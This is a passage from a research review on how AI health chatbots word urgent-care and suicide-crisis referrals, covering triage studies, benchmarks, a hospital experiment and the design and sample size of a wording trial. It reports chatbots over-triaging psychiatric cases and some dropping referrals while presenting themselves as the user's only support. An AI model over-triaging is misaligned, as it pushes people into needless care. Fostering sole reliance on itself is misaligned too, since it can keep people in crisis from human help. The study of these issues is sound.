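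The records set an upper limit on how many callers avoided care. Of the London callers advised to go to an emergency department, 22% went to an out-of-hours GP or a walk-in or urgent care service instead, and 34% had no recorded contact. Some of that 34% probably saw their own GP in the daytime. In Australia, where the records were more complete, about a fifth of callers given the same advice had no recorded care within two days, and only 2% had none before their next call to the helpline. Some of that fifth may have put off care out of fear, but others must have got better.

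The last explanation is that people who reject urgent advice are often right to do so. This was more plausible for older symptom checkers. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which symptom checkers made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error in 2015, but only 1.1 in 2020. Users who learned to discount the older tools may now be discounting warnings that are more often justified. Laypeople's own judgement is decent but not reliable. Cotte and colleagues cite research in which people recognised 82% of emergencies and missed 8% of critical cases entirely.

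The share of people who follow urgent advice doesn't show whether those who ignored it were right to. Suppose an assistant tells 100 people to go to an emergency department, and 40 of them need to go. If 42% go regardless of how ill they are, about 17 of the 40 get the care they need and 23 don't. If instead 32 of the 40 go, along with 10 of the 60 who don't need to, the total is still 42, but only 8 people miss care they need. A developer who saw only the 42% might make the warning more forceful in both cases, even though 50 of the 58 people who stayed away in the second case didn't need to go.

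## Referring people in a suicidal crisis

The 52-year-old may not know that tightness on the stairs can be dangerous, so a warning gives them new information. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide has already named the danger, and may be more afraid of the help. One user in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which gathered the views of users and clinicians, described the US crisis line 988 as a privacy risk because it had checked their location. A clinician warned that a reply with only a crisis number can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, according to Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*

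Some people do underestimate how serious their situation is. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) asked 772 people with severe suicidal thoughts why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough. These people need to hear that the helpline is for them, and that message is closer to an ordinary warning.

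### Whether chatbots recognise a psychiatric emergency

For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 112 vignettes about suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and other psychiatric problems. For each vignette, the chatbots got all the relevant facts in one message and chose routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment.

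The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Only 28 of the vignettes were emergencies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. In these trials, the chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but didn't recommend emergency care because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake in the asthma case.

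The chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, and 763 of them were too urgent. They were right only 19.6% of the time about cases that needed assessment within a week. These cases are hard to grade, and pairs of clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. But the errors followed a similar pattern when the researchers scored the chatbots against the clinicians' ratings.

Over-triage may do more harm here than with chest pain. An unneeded crisis banner, like those ChatGPT Health showed erratically, does almost no harm, but telling someone to go to hospital tonight when they need an appointment next week could confirm the fear that kept them from telling anyone. Weilnhammer and colleagues couldn't test this because no real users took part in their study. The messages in the study also had a median length of 564 words, probably much more than most people in distress would type.

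### After the user says no

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots to test what happens when a user declines a referral (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each conversation opened with a simulated user disclosing anything from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the chat, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." After the tenth refusal, or the first reply without a referral, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

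In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply included a referral, almost always to a specific service. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after users refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

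A warm reply can encourage the user to stay in the chat or to contact a person. These two invented replies to a refusal show the difference and are not clinical guidance:

> I'm here for you, and we can talk for as long as you like.

> I'm glad you told me, and we can keep talking. I'd also like you to have a person supporting you tonight. What puts you off contacting the crisis line?

Nepal and colleagues coded whether replies offered to keep talking and whether they presented the chatbot as the user's source of support, but didn't score warmth. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner presented themselves as the source of support more often (a rank correlation of −0.80). For example, Claude Opus 5 gave one user crisis numbers and, after the user refused, replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but didn't mention outside help again in that reply.

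The table shows how five of the chatbots handled refusals. The first four columns of figures give the share of replies to refusals, and the last gives the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked what stood in the way | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
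| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 2% | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43% | 1% | 98% | 100% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19% | 2% | 84% | 97% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's replies show that a chatbot can keep talking with a user while still referring them to outside help. None of the five chatbots often asked why the user didn't want help. Across all 17 chatbots, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%) asked this. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated the referral, which seems unlikely to persuade someone who has just rejected it.

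The main measure makes some chatbots look worse than they were, because it counts the first reply without a referral as the point where the chatbot stopped referring. A chatbot that paused once to ask about safety therefore scored the same as one that never brought up the referral again. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both stopped early by this measure, but Claude returned to the referral in 76% of conversations and DeepSeek in 1%.

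The newer version persisted less in all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. Chatbots persisted only slightly longer when users disclosed an intention to act (4.3 refusals on average) than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead (3.0).

The simulated user declined in the same words whatever the chatbot said, so the study can't show whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind. Some chatbots were also told in the script that they were the only one the user could talk to, which invites a reply like "I'm here." The researchers used the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may have.

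*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, also suggests that a reply can be safe without being helpful. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, 70.3% on giving resources the user could act on, and 46.0% on calming the situation.

### Answering people's objections

In an earlier trial, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied users of Koko, an app where people post about their problems and support each other. They reported it in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (2019). In 2017, software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. Koko had already randomly assigned about half of them to an extra step, in which a simple bot asked how likely they were to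 use the services, a question chatbots rarely ask.

Only 21.8% said "very likely". The bot asked the others what was stopping them and offered a short answer to each objection. The most common objections were "I just want to chat" (53%), not wanting the police called (43%) and having thoughts that were too intense (31%). People who worried about the police being called could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Reading this could raise the person's self-efficacy. The answer also has to be honest, because a false promise that the police would never come could destroy the person's trust.

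Several hours later, 41.3% of participants answered a follow-up message. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the extra-step group said they had used one of the services, compared with 39.8% in the other group. If none of the people who didn't answer used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, which is about 44 more people per 1,000 in the extra-step group.

That would still be a valuable gain from a few automated messages, but the evidence is weak. The bot had pressed one group to use the services, which may have made them more likely to say they had done so. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up. Whether people used a service did not detectably depend on which objections they explored or how many, so the question itself may have helped more than the answers. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

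Stated intentions were a poor guide to what people did. In the extra-step group, 69% of those who had said "very likely" later reported using a service, but so did 43% of those less willing. People in both groups reported using a crisis text line about three times as often as a suicide hotline. An assistant could therefore answer "I just want to chat" by suggesting a service where a person replies by text.

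Van der Burgt and colleagues tried to build on the Koko result. They randomly assigned 1,222 visitors to the Dutch helpline's website, all of whom had severe suicidal thoughts and were disinclined to contact the helpline, to see either general advice or a message that addressed their own objection. The tailored message included quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Among the 772 people who finished, those who saw the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 compared with 2.55 on a five-point scale). But 33.1% of them clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw general advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

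However, clicking doesn't mean that someone talked to a counsellor, and because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't tell who contacted it later. They also asked both groups what was holding them back, whereas Koko asked only one of its groups. If the question itself helps, comparing the two Dutch groups wouldn't show it.

### Making the referral inside the chat

In another earlier study, Habicht and colleagues (2024) evaluated Limbic, a chatbot that helps people complete a referral on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English service for anxiety and depression. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a separate study of the tool, explains that Limbic collects contact details, checks eligibility, asks about symptoms and attaches the answers to the referral.

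*An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024) describes an evaluation that included nearly 130,000 patients. Self-referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the Limbic chatbot and by 6% at services that used an ordinary web form. The increase with Limbic was larger among people from ethnic minorities (29%) and non-binary people (179%). Patients mentioned that the absence of a human reduced stigma.

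Limbic's users had already come to a treatment service's website, and most were not in a suicidal crisis. The services with and without Limbic may also have differed in other ways that affected referrals. Sin points out that more referrals don't necessarily lead to earlier or better treatment, since the delay may just move to the waiting list. Still, the Limbic study does show why an assistant might offer to start a referral with the user instead of giving them a link.

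### When to refer, keep talking or involve a friend

People who favour immediate referral have a strong practical argument that the crisis number needs to come first, because a chatbot can't visit anyone and the user may close the app at any moment. The clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* accepted that a referral can feel like abandonment but thought the risks of a language model providing crisis support were greater. The Koko trial is mildly encouraging, because at least 16% of the people who got only the list said they had used a service. However, every participant saw the list, so the trial can't show how many would have sought help without it.

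The case for continuing the conversation is that many people decline the first offer of help. An assistant that keeps talking with them can find out what is stopping them and offer again, as the Koko bot did. But repeating the offer without responding to the objection can put people off. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, quotes one who was frustrated that the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". That person went to sleep without calling.

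16% of respondents said they simply went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers counted this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though it isn't help-seeking. Someone who values getting through the night safely may therefore judge a long conversation more favourably than someone who counts only calls to a crisis line. The conversation could also replace human help. Nepal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's intentions to seek help from chatbots are largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from other people.

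A third approach is to involve someone the user already trusts, which avoids the fear of police, hospitals and strangers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets adults nominate such a person. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in, which includes none of the chat. Unlike the other two approaches, this one allows someone to reach the user even if the user doesn't make contact.

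The feature works only if the user has set it up and the contact has accepted. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user during sign-up, and that the feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Members of suicide-prevention support groups had told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which may make them reluctant to name anyone.

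Neither OpenAI's announcement nor NPR's report gives the number of users who reached a friend or a crisis service after ChatGPT suggested it. The closest figure is from a study of 376 callers to the US lifeline, cited in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. Of the callers referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it. These callers had already overcome their reluctance to talk to a stranger, so chatbot users may well follow referrals less often.

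An assistant can combine the three approaches by giving the crisis line number in its first reply, asking what makes it hard to call, and suggesting that the user contact a friend if they won't call. The approaches conflict mainly over what the assistant should do without the user's agreement. Alerting a friend could bring that friend to someone who would never have called, but people who know that an alert is possible may avoid mentioning suicide at all.

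## How to measure what happens after the conversation ends

An AI company knows what its assistant wrote and whether the user replied. If the user then sees a doctor, the visit appears in someone else's records. Most tests of health answers therefore evaluate only the answers themselves.

### What a benchmark can score

AI companies usually test health answers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. OpenAI's HealthBench, a prominent example, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and negative scores count as zero.

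One of HealthBench's seven themes is emergency referrals. In a sample question, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 8 for giving a dose of clotting factor, and 7 for mentioning fluids. It loses 10 for never directing the clinician to emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's assistant, which mentioned fluids but not calling for help. It got −3 points out of a possible 25, so its score was zero.

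An answer that waited until its tenth sentence to tell the user to call for help would have avoided the penalty but not earned the 10 points. HealthBench therefore scores order, which is part of framing, but the points reflect physicians' opinions about where the instruction belongs. Answer C would probably outscore answer A on such criteria. That wouldn't be evidence that C gets more people to a doctor, because the benchmark involves no patients.

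The emergency theme is better suited to checking triage. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 of the theme's 482 conversations, leaving out those for which the physicians had no single majority category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were non-emergencies, and 180 were cases where the urgency depended on further facts. Each of the five models wrongly chose immediate emergency care for at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies, but they recognised between 62% and 86% of the 180 uncertain cases. The models only had to choose a category, so the results don't show how they would word a warning.

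Scores also depend on how physicians write the criteria. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of 525 conversations, has some criteria that give full points for doing "at least one of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split these into separate items and regraded the same replies. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by about 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one model's quality.

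High ratings from physicians may not mean that users feel helped. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google experiment, collected ratings of chatbot conversations from both physicians and the users themselves, and found no significant correlation between the two.

### The Chinese hospital experiment

Medical records can show what happens after a conversation. *Directional AI Advice*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes the largest experiment to use them this way, which the team ran at a public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. Patients booked online with one of 117 participating doctors, on average about a day ahead. Right after booking, a randomly chosen half got a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits, 5,828 with access to the chatbot and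 5,838 without. Another 62 doctors saw only patients without access. The researchers compared them with the participating doctors and found no sign that the participating doctors had changed how they treated all their patients, including those without access.

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). The table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, of offering access to the chatbot and of using it.

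| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of offering access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed any medicine | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Doctor ordered any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Patient came back within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The third column is the intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone who got the link, including the 83% who never used it, with everyone who didn't. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, so comparing users with non-users would have mixed up the chatbot's effect with differences between the people.

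To estimate the effect on users, the researchers in effect attributed the whole difference to the 17% who used the chatbot:

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it = 4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points

This estimate is valid only if the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot. If that message alone had lowered prescriptions by one point, the effect on users would be 3.6 / 0.17, or about 21 points. Dividing by a small number magnifies errors, so the 4.6-point estimate is more trustworthy than the 27-point one. The 27-point estimate also applies only to patients who would accept such an offer.

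The changes in care matched what the chatbot had told people. It attached a caution to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge, which suggests that patients repeated the advice or asked for different treatment. Cautious wording in a chat can therefore affect what doctors prescribe, but it is unclear how much of the effect came from wording, because the control group had no chatbot and so missed the information as well as the cautions.

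The experiment can't show whether framing leads people to seek care, because every patient already had an appointment. The closest outcome is attendance, and patients missed 6.6% of appointments, with similar rates with and without access to the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the chatbot didn't deter anyone. If it had made its users five percentage points more likely to miss an appointment, the rates in the two groups would have differed by less than one point.

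The experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on surveys alone. Among patients who answered a survey after the visit, 84.5% of those with access said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with 90% of those without. But hospital records show that patients with access bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and access may have affected who did, since about 11% of patients with access answered, compared with 13.5% of those without.

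### Other ways to find out who got care

Most companies and researchers don't have a hospital's booking system, so the table lists other ways to observe what people do, with the main bias and privacy drawback of each.

| Method | Main bias | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Looking for a clinic is not the same as going | Researchers hold a history of people's health worries |
| Phone location | People also pass hospitals, work in them and visit patients | Researchers may learn where someone went and when |
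| Linked medical records | Care outside the records looks like no care | Someone has to match identities to diagnoses |
| Follow-up messages | People who reply may differ from those who don't, and the message may act as a reminder | Someone else may see the message on a shared phone |
| Diaries | Writing about a decision can change it | Researchers read intimate accounts, though people choose what to include |
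| Clinic studies | Everyone has already sought care | Staff read both the chat and the medical chart |

In *Web to World* (2010), White and Horvitz used search logs to study people who had looked up chest pain, muscle twitches or abdominal pain. In just over 4% of the sessions, the person went on to search for local care, such as a cardiologist or an urgent care clinic. The last page they viewed before that search mentioned a serious illness ahead of a harmless cause 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the last page in sessions without a search for care. This fits the idea that putting the serious cause first makes people more likely to seek help, but people who were already worried may have chosen more alarming pages.

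Three years later, the same researchers used phone data to get closer to measuring actual visits. In *From Web Search to Healthcare Utilization*, they treated a search made within 200 metres of a medical facility as a sign that the person had gone there. Within 30 days, 12.8% of searches for a doctor or clinic were followed by such a sign, compared with 2.3% of searches in general. The researchers excluded people who had searched near a facility before they first looked up a symptom, since they might live or work there. But they couldn't count visits by people who didn't search while they were there. And only 0.6% of the 34,750 sites on their map were outpatient services, so the method probably missed most visits to an ordinary doctor's office, which is the kind of visit that matters for the 52-year-old.

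To protect people's privacy, White and Horvitz deleted the coordinates early and kept only distances to facilities. The users had agreed to share their searches and location with Microsoft's app, but not specifically for a study of their medical visits. *From Health Search to Health Care*, a study of 9,740 people's search logs, suggests inferring visits from how people's searches change afterwards, without using location. A chatbot company could similarly look for users who return to ask about a test their doctor has ordered. This would count only people who come back, and a warning that made someone avoid the subject might also make them stop using the app.

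Linked records are more reliable, but the results can depend on how the records are linked. Lewis and colleagues studied helpline callers in Yorkshire and the Humber, matching calls to hospital visits by health service number and date of birth or, when those were missing, by combinations such as sex, date of birth and postcode. They found that 68.6% of callers advised to go to an emergency department did so within 48 hours, whereas the London study of the same helpline found 42%. Some of that gap may come from which hospitals each dataset covered and how well the matching worked. The authorities allowed the use of these records without patients' consent. A chatbot company would find matching harder because it may know a user only by an email address and would have to ask for the identifying details that make a health conversation most sensitive.

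Follow-up messages are easy to send, but few people answer them. Tan and colleagues invited users to report after 14 days whether they had seen a doctor, and got answers for 95 of 866 conversations. Only 22 of those answers came from the control group, so a result of 50% in that group would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

Diaries can explain why people decided to seek help or not, while records show only what they decided. The patient in *More than Decision Support* who went to have her ear examined was one of 25 people who wrote about their use of chatbots for four weeks. The researchers had told all of them at the start that chatbots don't replace professional care. This was responsible, but it also favoured seeing a doctor, so the study can't show how often people would have seen one if they hadn't been told this.

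Clinic studies give the best information about what was wrong with the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms to a Google system called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers read the patients' charts to find the final diagnosis, which AMIE had listed in 90% of cases. A trial of warnings needs similar checks, because a visit that seemed unnecessary at the time may turn out to have caught something. But in this study, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, there was no comparison group, and a physician corrected the AI's errors with each patient right after the chat.

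### A trial that varies only the wording

Researchers can't tell what caused a visit with any of these methods unless they also randomise what users read. ESSENCE had medical records but no control group. The AI Security Institute's trial had one, but relied on what people remembered instead of records. A good trial would need medical records, a control group, and two or more versions of the same medical advice.

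Tan and colleagues showed that it is practical to randomly assign people in the Google Health app to chatbots that share a model and interface and differ only in their hidden instructions. But the instructions changed what the chatbots talked about, so this wasn't a test of framing. They also randomised people too early. Of the 5,960 people assigned to a chatbot, only 1,656 started a conversation and 802 were included in the analysis. It would be better to randomise users after they describe a symptom but before the answer appears, then include all of them in the analysis, even those who close the app without reading the answer.

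To hold the medical content fixed, the system would decide before randomisation what the possible causes are, what level of care is needed and how soon, and which changes call for an ambulance. A second step would put those facts into the assigned wording. Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the trial would then read a sample of answers and record what each one advises, to catch any advice that changed along with the tone. Benchmarks such as CARE-Bench can also quickly show whether one wording makes the model's triage worse. The app's other features, such as booking buttons, would have to be identical in every group.

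As in the fear-appeal experiments, separating the effect of alarm from the effect of instructions requires four versions of the AI's reply, either calm or alarming and with either basic or detailed instructions. For the 52-year-old, the basic instructions would still say to see a doctor today, and the detailed ones would add whom to call, what to say and where to go if the office is closed.

The trial should measure at least four outcomes:

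| Outcome | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Timely, appropriate care | Records or confirmed reports of care at the right level within the time the clinicians set | A cardiologist's appointment in three months is not a success |
| Needless visits | Visits by users whom clinicians judged not to need one | Shows the cost of the extra warnings |
| Anxiety | The same short questionnaire the next day and two weeks later | Brief worry may be useful, while worry that lasts after a normal check-up is harm |
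| Later willingness to ask | Whether users raise the next symptom and act on the next warning | Shows whether false alarms wear people out |

The last outcome is the hardest to interpret, because someone who never asks again may have lost trust and someone who asks every night may be caught in the reassurance loop. Returning to the app is therefore not a success in itself, although a company that profits from use may be tempted to count it as one.

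Researchers also have to identify seriously ill users without relying on a diagnosis, because people who don't seek care don't get diagnosed. A wording that discouraged ill people from seeking care would also remove them from the count. One solution is for clinicians to judge how urgent each case is from what the user wrote before receiving the randomised answer. They will sometimes be wrong, but equally often in every group.

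### Stopping rules

If a user's message suggests an emergency, every group in the trial should get the same opening instruction to call 911, and only the text after it can vary. This protects users, but it means the trial would reveal little about how to word the most urgent warnings. It would mainly cover cases like chest tightness when climbing stairs, where someone needs care soon but not an ambulance.

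In Brodeur and colleagues' study, a physician watched every chat live and had to step in and stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress over the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria. Physicians can't watch hundreds of thousands of chats, so a large trial would need software to flag risky ones and clinicians to review the flagged chats and a random sample.

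A large trial also needs rules for stopping a whole group. An independent committee could stop a version if its users were clearly getting timely care less often, if reports linked it to serious harm, or if the clinicians checking its medical advice found that the advice had drifted. If the committee applied the usual 5% significance level at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 14%, so each look needs a stricter threshold. The committee might reasonably accept more false alarms for harm than for benefit, since stopping a harmless version early loses only information.

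Researchers should ask users for consent well before an urgent symptom arises, because a consent form shown after someone describes chest tightness would delay the warning. The form should say that the study compares ways of presenting health advice, but it should not describe the versions in enough detail to change how people react to them.

### How many users the trial needs

Suppose 40% of seriously ill users get timely care after one wording, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45% with another. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of seriously ill users needed in each group is roughly

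n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.40 and 0.45, this is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530.

Most users aren't seriously ill. If 2% are, each group needs 1,530 / 0.02 = 76,500 users to include 1,530 who are. If researchers lose touch with half the users, each group needs 153,000. The table shows how quickly the required group size grows as the effect gets smaller.

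| Rise in timely care | Seriously ill users per group | All users per group | All users per group if half drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 19,250 | 38,500 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 76,500 | 153,000 |
| 40% to 42% | 9,490 | 474,500 | 949,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because prompts and maps raised vaccination by only one to four points in the large trials. University researchers would struggle to recruit even the 306,000 people that the middle row requires for two groups, but that is only about 0.1% of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions in a week. In practice, AI companies would have to run the trial themselves or let outsiders run it on their systems.

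Researchers could shrink the trial by restricting it to riskier symptoms. If 10% of users with new chest tightness are seriously ill, 15,300 users per group would be enough, before allowing for those lost to follow-up, though the results might not apply to headaches. Needless visits are much easier to study because nearly all users are well and so could make one. With about 75,000 well users in each group, the trial could detect a rise from 10% to about 10.4% in the share who make a needless visit.

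A test of all four versions can measure the average effects of alarm and of detailed instructions with the same 306,000 people, because half of all users get an alarming answer and half get detailed instructions. Detecting a five-point difference between alarm's effect with detailed instructions and its effect with bare ones takes about four times as many people, or 1.2 million. Witte's model predicts this kind of difference, and the number of people needed to detect it helps explain why small experiments haven't settled the question.

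### When outcomes are missing

Doubling the number of users makes up for missing follow-up replies but doesn't correct the bias in who replies. If an alarming answer makes some people avoid the subject, they may ignore the follow-up message for the same reason, and the replies that do arrive will make the alarming answer look better than it is.

Researchers can work out how much missing outcomes could matter by filling them in with extreme guesses. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 seriously ill users, and researchers learn what happened to 500 of them.

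| Assumption | Got care, bare instructions | Got care, detailed instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the missing users | 200 of 500 (40%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | +5 points |
| Worst case for detailed instructions | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | −47.5 points |
| Best case for detailed instructions | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) | +52.5 points |

In the worst case, all the missing users in the first group got care and none in the second did. The best case is the opposite. So the data alone can't show whether detailed instructions helped or did serious harm, no matter how many users the trial enrols.

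Such extremes are implausible, so it also helps to calculate how big a difference among the missing users would cancel the result. Here, five points would be enough. If 40% of the missing users in the first group got care and 35% in the second did, the two groups would be equal overall. A gap that small is easy to believe, particularly when one version is more alarming than the other.

To show a five-point gain in help-seeking even under the worst assumptions about users whose outcomes are missing, researchers would have to know the outcomes of more than 95% of users in each group, before allowing for chance. Follow-up messages won't achieve that. Linked health records might, for users who consent to the linkage and whose care the records cover.

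A cheaper option is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose researchers pick 100 of the 500 silent users in each group, phone them repeatedly and reach 90. Those 90 can represent about 90% of the silent half, so outcomes remain unknown for only about 5% of each group. The gap between the worst and best cases then shrinks from 100 points to about 10, though the small sample adds considerable random error.
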